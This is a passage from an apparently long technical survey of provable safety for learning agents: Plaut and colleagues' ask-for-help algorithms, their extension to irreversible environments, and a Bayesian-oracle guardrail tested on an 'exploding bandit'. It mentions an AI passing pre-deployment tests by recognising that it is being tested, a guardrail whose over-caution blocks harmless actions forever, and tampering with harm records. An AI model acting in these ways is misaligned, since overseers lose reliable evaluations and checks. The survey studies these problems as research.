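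The search in step 3 considers only inputs with the same action because local generalization does not carry over from one action to another. If the advisor ignored a 3 mm spot, that supports ignoring a 3.1 mm spot but not operating on it.

### Few mistakes, each of them small

A mistake here is a step on which the policy Hedge draws proposes a different action from the advisor's. If the list has N policies and the agent makes random queries with probability p, Hedge's expected number of mistakes is at most (ln N)/p² plus the number that the best policy on the list would make. With p = 1/√(εT), the first term is εT·ln N.

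The distance check limits the loss from each mistake. When the agent acts alone, it has seen the advisor take the same action on some input within ε^(1/n), so its payoff is at most L·ε^(1/n) below the advisor's. This bound holds on every step, even if Hedge has learned nothing.

In a one-dimensional problem with T = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁴, L = 1, uniform inputs and a VC dimension of 1, the list has at most 410,000 policies, and the expected number of mistakes is at most about 1,400. With Hedge alone, any of these mistakes could be fatal. With the distance check alone, each mistake would add at most 0.0001 to the regret, but the agent might make one on every step, for a total regret of 100. Using both limits the regret to about 1,400 × 0.0001 = 0.14.

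The agent must also not query too often in step 3. Inputs in its memory can lie within ε^(1/n) of each other, so spacing alone does not limit how many there can be. For example, suppose Hedge proposes action 1, the input is unfamiliar, and the advisor takes action 0. On a nearly identical input, Hedge may propose action 1 again, find no earlier example of action 1 nearby, and query again.

The proof therefore splits these queries by whether Hedge proposed the right action. The queries where it proposed the wrong action can't outnumber its mistakes, which are already bounded. The queries where it proposed the right action are more than ε^(1/n) away from others with the same action, so only a limited number fit in the space.

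### Safety against queries

Let d be the dimension of the class (VC or Littlestone), D the largest distance between any two inputs, and m the advisor's minimum payoff. For two actions, Theorem 5.1 gives these bounds, up to constant factors:

regret ≤ (d·L/(σ·m)) · T·ε^(1+1/n) · ln(T + 1/ε)

queries ≤ √(T/ε) + (d/σ)·T·ε·ln(T + 1/ε) + Dⁿ/ε

In the Littlestone case, the bounds do not depend on σ. The theorem requires ε to lie between 1/T and (m/(2L))ⁿ. With k actions, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm per action to predict whether the advisor would take that action. Both bounds then grow by a factor of k.

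The designer uses ε to trade safety against queries. A smaller ε means more random queries and a stricter standard for what counts as familiar. For one-dimensional inputs, a million steps and all other quantities equal to 1, the bounds are as follows, with constants and logarithms omitted:

| ε | Regret | Random queries | Queries on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
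| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0001 | 320,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 1 | 32,000 | 2,000 |
| 10⁻² | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the first row, the agent queries at every step, so it adds no risk. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ cuts the regret a hundredfold and roughly quadruples the number of queries. This is a much better tradeoff than for Kosoy's agent with a sane advisor, where cutting the risk bound tenfold required raising the cap on delegations tenfold.

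Theorem 5.2 sets ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which is the 10⁻⁴ row in this example. Omitting everything except the dependence on T, it gives

regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) · ln T

queries of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ln T.

The regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent queries both go to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues conclude that an agent that can learn a class of policies when nothing is at stake can also learn it when mistakes may be catastrophic, provided it can ask for help.

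The agent doesn't need to know L or σ to run the algorithm. But the regret is proportional to L, so designers who don't know L don't know how safe the agent is. With L = 100, the regret of 0.01 becomes 1.

The algorithm needs to know the horizon T. Plaut and colleagues suggest the usual remedy of restarting the algorithm with twice the horizon each time the current one runs out. Total regret stays finite under this scheme but can't go to zero, because the risk from early phases still counts. In one dimension, if the first phase lasts a million steps and has a regret of 0.01, the total over all phases is about 0.05, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

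### The cost of dimension

The exponents in Theorem 5.2 get worse quickly as inputs become more complex. For a million steps, again without constants and logarithms:

| Dimension n | Distance that counts as familiar | Mistakes | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.063 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 0.081 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 530,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

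With ten dimensions, the agent queries the advisor on 72% of steps, and the bound still allows a 40% chance of catastrophe when the advisor is perfectly safe. The agent makes only about two mistakes, but it treats an example as familiar at a distance of 0.27, where the advisor's action may be 27 percentage points less safe.

This happens because examples cover a high-dimensional space thinly. To halve the distance to the nearest example, the agent needs about twice as many examples in one dimension, but about 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

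The query bound is weaker still once the omitted constants are included, because its last term hides a factor that grows exponentially with n. For ten dimensions and D = 1, the proof allows about 600 million queries per action, so the bound permits a query on every step. Changing ε helps little. At the smallest value, ε = 1/T, the regret formula gives 0.25, although the agent then queries on every step and its real regret is zero. For L = 1 and a perfectly safe advisor, the permitted range of ε is empty from 20 dimensions upwards at this horizon.

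A longer horizon would eventually reduce the regret. To reach a regret of 0.01 in n dimensions, the agent needs about 10^(4n+2) steps, which is a million for n = 1 and 10⁴² for n = 10. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so an agent that took such images as raw input would need about 10¹²²⁹⁰ steps. In each case it would still query on 10% of steps, because at this setting the query rate is the square root of the regret.

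Real inputs may vary in far fewer ways than their raw encoding allows. For example, most combinations of pixel values look like static, which a car's camera never records. An encoding with a few meaningful dimensions would make the bounds much more useful, but someone would have to find one in which local generalization still holds.

### A sharper bound for one dimension

The main theorem leaves open whether an agent can avoid catastrophe when the class has finite VC dimension and the adversary chooses inputs exactly. Plaut and colleagues show that it can in at least one such case, using a different algorithm for one-dimensional inputs. The advisor's policy must divide the line into at most K segments, with a single action on each, as a threshold policy does with two.

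The agent divides the line into intervals of length 1/b. It queries the advisor once in each interval it visits, then repeats the advisor's action there. Once it has used an interval T/b times, it splits the interval in half. One half already contains the earlier query, so the agent queries again only when an input falls in the other half.

The agent can make mistakes only in an interval that contains a boundary between two segments. It uses this interval at most T/b times, at a cost of at most L/b each time, and then moves to one half as long. The costs along the way add up to at most

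(L·T/b²) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/b²

for each boundary. The sum of all gaps between the advisor's payoffs and the agent's is therefore at most 2LKT/b², and the logarithmic regret is at most 4LKT/(b²·m). The agent makes at most (D+4)·b queries.

These bounds have no hidden constants. For a threshold policy with T = 10⁶, b = 20,000 and L = D = m = 1, the agent makes at most 100,000 queries and its regret is at most 0.02. This regret bound is lower than the 0.14 calculated for the main algorithm, and it holds even against an adversary that chooses the exact position of every input.

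In standard online learning, the same adversary could force endless mistakes, because thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. It can do so here too, but the inputs in its halving strategy get closer and closer to the cutoff, where local generalization makes the wrong action almost as safe as the right one. In this respect, avoiding catastrophe with an advisor is easier than standard online learning. However, this algorithm, unlike the main one, needs direct access to the encoding.

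### What the algorithm still takes for granted

The agent uses no prior or posterior, but it still needs a form of realizability, because the advisor's policy must belong to the class the agent starts with. In the proof, if the best policy on the list differs from the advisor on 1% of inputs, the bound on mistakes rises by 1% of T. In the one-dimensional example, that is 10,000 extra mistakes at up to 0.0001 each, which adds as much as 1 to the regret.

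This is serious, but the imitator had no protection against an error shared by all its top policies. Here, the distance check doesn't depend on what the policies predict, so the agent still asks about unfamiliar inputs, and the loss from any single mistake is at most L·ε^(1/n).

The advisor must also always give the same answer to the same input, which real people don't do. If someone makes a mistake when queried, the agent stores the wrong action as an example of what is safe, and may repeat it on similar inputs whenever Hedge proposes it.

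Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference mainly because it is hard to compute in complex environments. But their own algorithm also takes a lot of computation, because it has to consult every policy on its list. The list has up to 410,000 policies in the example with a VC dimension of 1, and up to 7 × 10¹⁶ in the example with a VC dimension of 3. They hope to adapt faster methods from standard online learning, and they think it is too early to give up on Bayesian approaches.

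### What fails without local generalization

Plaut and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. In their example, inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the advisor takes action 1 inside a single interval and action 0 everywhere else. The class of such policies is simple, with a VC dimension of 2. Any action that differs from the advisor's is fatal.

Suppose the line is divided into 30,000 sections and one of them, chosen at random, is the special interval. An agent that makes 1,000 queries over a million steps has at most a 1 in 30 chance of querying in that section. About 33 inputs will fall there, and taking action 0 on any of them causes a catastrophe. If the agent instead tries action 1 in a section where it has never queried, that section is almost certainly the wrong one, which also causes a catastrophe. The agent's chance of catastrophe is therefore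 about 97%, and it approaches 100% as the number of steps T grows if the number of queries grows more slowly than T.

Hedge can learn this policy with few mistakes, but a single mistake is enough. Without local generalization, nothing limits its cost.

### Is local generalization plausible?

Whether the assumption holds depends on the encoding. Suppose the danger of a spot on an X-ray jumps abruptly at 3 mm. If the encoding has one dimension for size, a spot just below 3 mm and one just above it are almost the same input, but the advisor ignores the first and treats the second, so no finite L satisfies the assumption.

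Plaut and colleagues reply that such spots are not really similar, and that a better encoding would place them far apart. The agent needs only a way to find the distance from the current input to the nearest earlier input with a given action, not the encoding itself. They argue that recognising an unfamiliar input is easier than constructing a full encoding, though still difficult.

This makes the agent's task easier, but the distances it receives must still reflect differences in risk. Two photographs of a road may differ in only a few hundred of their million pixels, and those pixels may show a child in the second photograph. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would give a small distance between the two, so the agent could treat the second as familiar and drive on because the advisor did so in the first.

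Researchers have developed many methods for detecting inputs that differ from a system's training data, and Plaut and colleagues suggest using one of them. It is an open question whether existing methods measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalization, and experiments can help answer it.

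## Earning reward as well as staying safe when mistakes are permanent

An agent that stands still forever may avoid catastrophe, but it is useless. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues study an agent that must earn reward as well as stay safe. They prove that it can earn nearly as much as its advisor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps, even if mistakes are permanent and there are infinitely many states. They know of no earlier proof of this. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

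### Two separate runs

The model in the previous section compares the agent with the advisor only in the situations the agent meets, so it doesn't penalise the agent for driving onto a frozen lake.

In a Markov decision process, the agent's action influences the next state, so a bad action can do most of its harm through where it leads. Regret therefore compares two separate runs of T steps from the same start:

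regret = advisor's expected total reward on its own run − agent's expected total reward on its own run.

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0. If the advisor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T−1. Under the earlier comparison, nothing the agent does after the first step would count as a mistake, because every action in Hell gives the same reward.

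The new definition makes the proof harder. Once the agent's and advisor's runs visit different states, we can infer little about what the agent should have done on step 1,000 from what the advisor did on step 1,000 of its own run.

### First reduction: from constant feedback to queries

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which carries a guarantee for one problem over to a harder one.

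The algorithm adapts an ordinary online learner, which predicts the advisor's action on every step and then finds out whether it was right. To save queries, the algorithm asks the advisor with probability k/T on each step, which gives k queries on average over T steps. The learner still predicts on every step but learns only from the steps with a query.

If the original learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new one makes at most

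(T/k) · R(k)

mistakes in T steps, on average. With a million steps and 100,000 queries, each mistake on a queried step stands for about ten mistakes overall. The queried steps are a fair sample because the state and the prediction are both fixed before the random draw that decides whether to query.

For typical learners, R(k) is of order √k. This is too large for the third reduction, because in two or more dimensions no settings would then make both regret and queries sublinear. Plaut and colleagues get a smaller R(k) by using the assumption that the advisor's policy belongs to a known class. Some policy in the class then never makes a wrong prediction, so the learner can penalise errors heavily. It multiplies a policy's weight by 1/e for each wrong prediction, a cut of about 63%. The earlier algorithm cut the weight by only 0.7% in the previous section's example.

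If the agent queries at random with probability p and its list contains N policies, the bound on mistakes is now proportional to (ln N)/p instead of (ln N)/p². At p = 10%, the new bound is ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

### Second reduction: from queries to avoiding catastrophe

The second reduction adds the distance check from the previous section to any learner of this kind. Here ε now means the largest distance that counts as familiar. Each mistake then adds at most L·ε to the chance of catastrophe, so M mistakes add at most L·ε·M.

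When the distance check triggers a query, the learner updates its weights on the answer only if the random draw would also have triggered one, so it ignores most of these answers. This wastes information, but the first reduction requires a fair sample of all states, and updating on every answer would bias the sample toward unfamiliar ones.

The new version has a better tradeoff between queries and regret than the algorithm Plaut and colleagues published in 2024. In two dimensions, with about T^0.9 queries and ignoring logarithms, it improves the regret bound from order T^(−0.2) to order T^(−0.35). It also works with a plain sum of the gaps between the advisor's payoffs and the agent's, so the advisor's payoff no longer has to stay above a positive minimum.

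### Third reduction: from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general must also earn high reward.

An agent that stands still avoids many catastrophes and earns nothing, but it doesn't satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee covers every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization, including payoffs under which standing still is fatal. The agent never observes the payoffs, so it can't adapt to them, and the same behaviour has to satisfy the guarantee for all of them.

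The proof can therefore define a catastrophe afterwards, as landing outside a set of states chosen for each step. The guarantee then limits how much less likely the agent's actions are to lead into these sets than the advisor's would have been. Since this holds for any choice of sets, it limits how far the agent's actions can shift the probabilities of the next states in any direction.

To turn this into a bound on reward, Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts:

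- *State-based regret* is the reward the advisor earns on its own run, minus what its actions would earn in the states the agent visits.
- *Action-based regret* is what the advisor's actions would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent's own actions earn there.

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, all T−1 units of regret are state-based. The action-based regret is zero because, in Hell, the advisor's action would earn no more than the agent's.

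The harder part is to bound the state-based regret. Let the gap on a given step be the total variation distance between the two runs' states, or the most by which their probabilities for any set of states differ. Let C be the bound from the second reduction, L·ε·M. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Both runs start from the same distribution, so the gap is zero on the first step.
2. If the agent takes the advisor's action, the gap can't grow, because applying the same policy to two distributions never moves them further apart.
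3. The gap therefore grows only through the agent's own deviations, and the second reduction limits their combined effect to C.
4. The gap is at most C on every step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the state-based regret is at most C per step, or T·C in total.

The action-based regret is at most M, since each mistake loses at most one unit of immediate reward. Altogether,

regret ≤ M + T·C.

If C stayed constant as T grew, this bound would be linear in T and the agent might never learn. So the previous section's requirement that total regret go to zero also makes the bound on reward useful.

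For two dimensions and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, ε is 0.01 and the agent makes about ten mistakes. Each mistake shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.01, so the gap never exceeds 0.1. The state-based regret is at most 100,000 units and the action-based regret at most ten, so nearly all the reward the agent can lose comes from the states its mistakes lead to.

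The agent's errors can't compound the way they often do in imitation learning, because the bound on mistakes applies to the states the agent itself reaches, even if an adversary chooses those states in response to its behaviour. An environment with fixed transition probabilities is a special case of such an adversary.

### The theorem and its exponents

The final theorem allows infinitely many states, each described by n numbers that the agent can observe. Some states may be impossible to leave, and nothing ever resets the agent. The theorem makes these assumptions:

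- The advisor follows a fixed policy from a known class. The class has finite Littlestone dimension d, or it has finite VC dimension d and the transitions are smoothed.
- Local generalization holds for transitions. If the agent takes the advisor's action for a similar state instead of the current one, the distribution of the next state changes by at most L times the distance between the two states, measured in total variation.

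The theorem states that regret is of order

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d·ln T + 1/σ)

and the expected number of queries is of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ).

As before, σ measures the smoothing and D is the largest distance between states the agent visits. In the Littlestone case, the terms with σ drop out. The designer sets k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The rewards only need to lie between 0 and 1, and the advisor doesn't have to be optimal.

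The exponent is 3/4 in one dimension, 5/6 in two and 21/22 in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions. However, they note that in 2012 Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko obtained the same regret exponent for infinite environments where every mistake is recoverable, so the slow rate is not specific to permanent mistakes.

### From lost reward to the probability of catastrophe

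The theorem holds for every reward function, including one that gives 1 per step before a catastrophe and 0 afterwards. With this reward, regret is the expected number of steps the agent spends after a catastrophe, minus the same number for the advisor. Suppose the advisor never causes a catastrophe. An agent that causes one in the first half of a T-step run loses at least T/2 reward, so the probability of this is at most 2·regret/T.

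This argument says little about catastrophes near the end, which cost few units. The bound on the gap covers them too. If a catastrophe means entering states that the agent can never leave, the agent is in one of those states at the end exactly when it has ever entered one. Therefore

agent's probability of catastrophe ≤ advisor's probability + C,

where C is of the same order as the theorem's bound on regret divided by T.

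For a million steps in two dimensions, T^(5/6) is 100,000. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent loses up to 100,000 units of reward, makes 100,000 queries and adds at most 10% to the risk of catastrophe.

The constants in the proof make the bound much weaker. The table includes them for two actions, a VC dimension of 1, L = D = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Horizon T | Share of steps with a query | Added risk, constants and logarithms omitted | Added risk, full bound |
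|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 16% | 10% | above 100% |
| 10⁹ | 3.8% | 3.2% | above 100% |
| 10¹² | 1.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

At a million steps, the proof allows 293 mistakes, each of which can add as much as 1% to the risk. The designers could lower the bound by choosing k and ε differently, but the agent would then query more often. Even if it queried on half of all steps, the best settings would still leave a bound of about 60%. Most of the factor between the last two columns comes from ln N, where N is the number of policies on the agent's list. At a million steps, the list can contain 41 million policies.

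A more careful advisor doesn't reduce the added term C, so even with an advisor whose total risk is one in a billion, the agent's bound at 10²⁴ steps is still 0.9%. By contrast, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator never makes an action more than twice as likely as the advisor would, as long as the true policy is in its top set.

The bound on the gap also covers only events that the state records at a single step. If an observer gradually becomes suspicious of the agent's behaviour, that counts as an event only if the state includes the observer's beliefs or the evidence behind them, and adding those would increase the state's dimension.

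### Help in the form of roll-outs

An advisor can provide roll-outs instead of demonstrating actions. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner chooses a policy and, only when it needs to, requests a roll-out, which is a record of what happens when that policy is followed from the current state. In a large class of environments with permanent mistakes, the algorithm achieves what the paper calls active regret of order √T, using roll-outs whose total length is only of order ln T steps.

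For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14, compared with 100,000 for both regret and queries in the two-dimensional example above. These figures aren't directly comparable because, according to Plaut and colleagues, the roll-out method assumes finitely many states and its regret bound is proportional to their number. With 1,000 states, that factor alone would raise the regret from 1,000 to a million, which is all the reward available.

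The roll-out bound also depends on γ*, a parameter that reflects how bad an irreversible action can be in a given environment, so it may be weak where a mistake would be very bad. Plaut and colleagues' bound has no such parameter and applies equally to every environment that satisfies their assumptions.

Roll-outs and demonstrations are also practical in different settings. In a grid world, a simulator can follow a dangerous policy without harming anyone. Maillard and colleagues tested their algorithm in grid worlds, where it did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard exploration algorithms. A surgeon can demonstrate the next step of an operation, but can't try out the learner's plan on the patient and then start again. However, roll-outs can show the results of a policy that no person would think of following, while demonstrations show only what the advisor would do.

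### Smooth transitions and switching points

The smoothing condition is more demanding than in the previous section because it now applies to the environment's own transitions. A deterministic environment puts all the probability on a single next state, so it can satisfy the condition only if the agent can reach at most 1/σ states, or ten for σ = 0.1. In a larger deterministic environment, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which even simple threshold policies don't have.

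Local generalization for transitions can also fail when every available action is safe. For example, a driver might pass an obstacle on the left if it is slightly right of centre, and on the right otherwise. When the obstacle is near the centre, both choices are equally safe, so the assumption about the chance of catastrophe can still hold. But they lead to entirely different positions on the road. The advisor's actions on two almost identical inputs then produce next-state distributions that differ as much as possible in total variation, so no finite L satisfies the new assumption.

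A weaker assumption would avoid this problem. Let the payoff of an action be 1/T times the expected total reward if the agent took that action and the advisor made every later choice. By a standard identity in reinforcement learning, the gaps between the advisor's payoffs and the agent's then add up to exactly regret divided by T. The second reduction bounds this sum directly, provided that these payoffs satisfy local generalization. Passing the obstacle on a different side from the advisor would then add nothing to the sum if both sides were equally good. Plaut and colleagues mention that other researchers usually split regret by long-term value, but don't develop such a version themselves.

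### Recognising the unfamiliar

The agent must also measure distances between states without error. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody yet knows how to build. They suggest that future work use a more realistic model of such detectors or a less strict form of local generalization.

They also propose giving the agent an initial set of recorded demonstrations, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with its own queries. They suggest the agent could also learn from harm that isn't catastrophic, as a person might take more care with food after surviving a serious case of food poisoning. The present algorithm can't do this because it uses only the states and the advisor's answers.

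### The advisor's performance as the target

As in the previous section, the advisor must always act the same way in the same state. A surgeon who makes different choices when tired violates this assumption, unless the state records how tired the surgeon is.

A more fundamental limit is that the guarantee is strong enough to also keep the agent from *exceeding* the advisor's total reward by more than the regret bound. If r is a reward function with values between 0 and 1, so is 1−r, and applying the theorem to 1−r gives this result. As T grows, the difference between their average rewards per step goes to zero, however mediocre the advisor is.

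The agent thus earns reward only by imitating its advisor. To do better, it would have to use the rewards it receives, as Kosoy's agent does in environments with finitely many states. But Plaut and colleagues don't have to assume that the advisor avoids every trap or occasionally takes optimal actions.

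## An oracle that estimates the risk of each action

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks its advisor what to do. An agent can instead propose its own actions and have them checked by an oracle that never acts. Before each action, the oracle estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if this bound exceeds a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) studies when such a bound holds even though the true environment is unknown.

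The agent doesn't have to resemble any person, so it could in principle do much better than an advisor. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, explains why every action should be checked. Tests before deployment are spot checks, and a system may pass them because it recognises that it is being tested.

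### Harm as a yes-or-no variable

The safety specification is a variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The oracle has a list of hypotheses about the world, with a posterior weight on each. Given the current situation, a proposed action and the data so far, each hypothesis yields a probability that H = 1. For example, a hypothesis might predict the next state, and a fixed rule might say how likely each state is to be harmful. The harm probability is then

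Σ (probability of the next state) × (probability that this state is harmful),

summed over all possible next states.

The data don't have to contain examples of harm. The rule could come from a language model that has learned about human preferences, though perhaps not reliably. Hypotheses can also differ in how they interpret the specification, so the posterior covers uncertainty about what the designers meant by harm.

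A rule that covers only harm at the next step would let the agent light a fuse, because the explosion comes later. The designers could define H as harm at any later time, but each hypothesis would then also have to predict the agent's later actions.

### What an average can hide

Suppose three hypotheses started with equal weights, and the data have since moved them to these values:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability that the action causes harm |
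|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 15% |

The weighted average is 0.87%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold permits the action. If C is true, the real risk is 15%, and an agent that takes the action 20 times has a 96% chance of causing harm.

If the weights are calibrated, the average of 0.87% is the right figure over many such cases, but the designers want a guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis is true. The paper compares the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action. Listening only to the most worried member would be safe, but some members' theories fit the evidence much worse than others. The oracle therefore looks for a hypothesis that is both cautious and plausible.

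### A cautious estimate from independent data

The simpler result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The hypotheses must be countable and distinct, and they must include the truth, with a positive prior weight.

The oracle multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by its harm probability, picks the hypothesis with the largest product, and reports that hypothesis's harm probability. In the example, C has the largest product, so the estimate is 15% and the guardrail blocks the action. Proposition 3.3 states that, with probability 1, after some point this estimate is never below the true harm probability for any action.

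The proof is short. With independent data, the truth's posterior weight tends to 1, so the truth eventually outweighs every other hypothesis. From then on, let w and h be the truth's weight and harm probability, and let w′ and h′ be those of the chosen hypothesis. Then

w·h′ ≥ w′·h′ ≥ w·h.

The left inequality holds because the true hypothesis has the largest weight, and the right one holds because the chosen hypothesis has the largest product. Dividing by w gives h′ ≥ h.

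The proposition doesn't specify when that point arrives. On average, each observation raises the log of the ratio of the truth's weight to a rival's by the KL divergence of the truth from the rival. If some event has a probability of 10% under the truth and 20% under the rival, the divergence is 0.037 nats per observation. If the truth starts with a thousandth of the rival's weight, it needs about 190 observations to catch up.

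Caution also contributes less to the guarantee than it seems to. Once the truth is the most likely hypothesis, an oracle that simply trusted the most likely hypothesis would estimate the risk exactly. Caution helps before then, because the right-hand inequality always holds and the true harm probability is therefore never more than w′/w times the estimate.

### Data that depend on the agent's own actions

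As an agent learns, its behaviour changes, and so does the data it collects. The observations are then not independent, and the posterior weight of the true hypothesis may never approach 1. The oracle therefore keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, chosen by the same rule as the top set of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, which includes every hypothesis with a posterior weight of at least α. It reports the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the set gives.

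Let w now be the prior weight of the truth. Proposition 4.5 states that if α < δ·w, then with probability at least 1−δ, the oracle's estimate is at least the true harm probability for every action at every step.

As with the imitator, the martingale argument shows that the truth stays in the set with at least this probability. When it does, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one.

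This result covers all actions at once, so an agent can't weaken it by searching thousands of actions for one that passes. It also can't be improved in general. The paper constructs a case in which, with probability δ, a single misleading observation cuts the weight on the truth to about δ times its prior, and no later evidence restores it.

There is also a weaker bound that doesn't need the set. It divides the largest product of weight and harm probability by δ·w. With δ = 5%, the rules compare as follows in the example:

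| Rule | Estimated harm | Decision at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.87% | permit |
| Hypothesis with the largest product | 15% | block |
| Weaker bound | 45% | block |
| Highest in the set, α = 0.016 | 15% | block |
| Highest in the set, α = 0.1 | 0.2% | permit |

In the last row, the set leaves out C. The chance that it ever leaves out the truth could be as high as 30%.

If the truth's prior weight were 10⁻⁶ instead of a third, the weaker bound would be 150,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The set-based estimate can't exceed 1, but a smaller prior requires a smaller α. With w = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸, so a hypothesis with a posterior weight of one in 100 million can block an action. The researchers also expect the set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

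### How a threshold accumulates

The failure probability δ covers the agent's whole existence, but the threshold C applies to each action separately. Over T actions, the total risk is at most δ + C·T. If every action is exactly at the threshold, the risk apart from δ is:

| Threshold C | 25 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
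| 0.1% | 2.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0025% | 0.1% | 1% |

This worst case is realistic if risky actions earn more reward, because the agent then tends to choose actions just below the threshold. To keep the total fixed, the designers have to lower C in proportion to 1/T.

They could instead have the guardrail add up the bounds of all the actions it permits, and block any action that would take the sum above a budget B. The total risk would then be at most δ + B at any horizon. With a budget of 1%, the agent could take an important action with a bound of 0.5%, which a threshold of 0.0001% would forbid. Once the budget ran out, though, only actions with a bound of zero could pass. This rule does not appear in the paper, but it follows easily from Proposition 4.5.

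### Blocked actions teach nothing

Suppose A is true in the three-hypothesis example, so the action is nearly harmless. If the agent could take it, each harmless result would count against C. With α = 0.016, eight such results would remove C from the set, and the guardrail would then permit the action. But the guardrail blocks even the first attempt, so the agent never gets this evidence. Blocking the action is reasonable, because if C were true, the probability of harm over eight attempts would be 73%.

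The agent can learn about the action only from other sources, such as safe actions that bear on the same question. The earlier environment with two actions, one of them fatal, has no such sources. A cautious oracle blocks both actions forever, so the agent survives but never learns which one is fatal.

The paper lists over-caution as an open problem, because some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. It suggests using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The oracle would then add to the advisor's protection, but the advisor would still be needed.

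### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the guardrails on a bandit with ten actions, called arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The 1,024 possible lists start with equal weights, and there are few enough of them for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly.

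If a reward exceeds a limit E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. E is the average reward one would expect from the best arm, about 4.1. An arm that averages exactly E explodes half the time, and one that averages 1.28 less explodes 10% of the time. The researchers chose this conflict between reward and safety to mimic cases such as a company whose profits depend on taking risks.

An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The agent favours arms that it expects to pay well, but picks partly at random among those the guardrail permits. If the guardrail rejects every arm, the episode ends. These were the results over 10,000 episodes for different thresholds C:

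| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True harm probability ("cheating") | near zero at small C, frequent at C = 0.1 | generally higher than with the average |
| Average over the posterior | zero at small C, frequent at larger C | generally lower than with the true probability |
| Highest in the set, α near 1 | frequent | higher with more risk, until early deaths reduce it at C = 0.1 |
| Highest in the set, α near 0 | few, even at larger C | low |
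| Hypothesis with the largest product | few | low |

With intermediate values of α, the set-based guardrail did about as well as the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. At C = 0.1, deaths were frequent even with a perfect oracle, as expected, since that threshold allows a 93% risk over 25 steps.

The low rewards for small α follow from the set-up. The theorem gives a guarantee only if α is below 1/1,024, and the set then starts with all 1,024 hypotheses. Under one of them, every feature counts, so an arm can pass at C = 0.1 only if it has at most two features. In about 57% of episodes, no arm qualifies and the episode ends before the agent acts. At C = 0.01, this happens in about 90% of episodes.

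The rule based on the largest product probably blocks so much because it gives unlikely hypotheses a lot of influence. If the leading hypothesis has nearly all the weight and a harm probability of 0.01%, a rival with a weight of only 0.02% and a harm probability of 100% has a larger product.

A separate test measured how often the set-based estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. The agent chose arms at random, with no blocking and no deaths. At larger values of α, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But at these values, it was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 50%. The less dangerous arms raised the overall rate, so that rate is a poor measure of how well a guardrail catches the most dangerous actions.

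### When the record of harm can be wrong

An oracle that learns from recorded harm can also come to favor the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts when harm occurs, and a second predicts when the system records it. As long as the recording works, they make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. If someone tampers with the recording, the next observations fit the second hypothesis better. For instance, if the true hypothesis gave a false "no harm" entry a probability of 0.1% and the second gave it 100%, one such entry would cut the true hypothesis's relative weight by a factor of 1,000.

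If α is small enough, both hypotheses are probably in the set until the recording first fails. If the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But like the pessimistic agent, it may have no protection after the first occurrence.

### Is the truth on the list?

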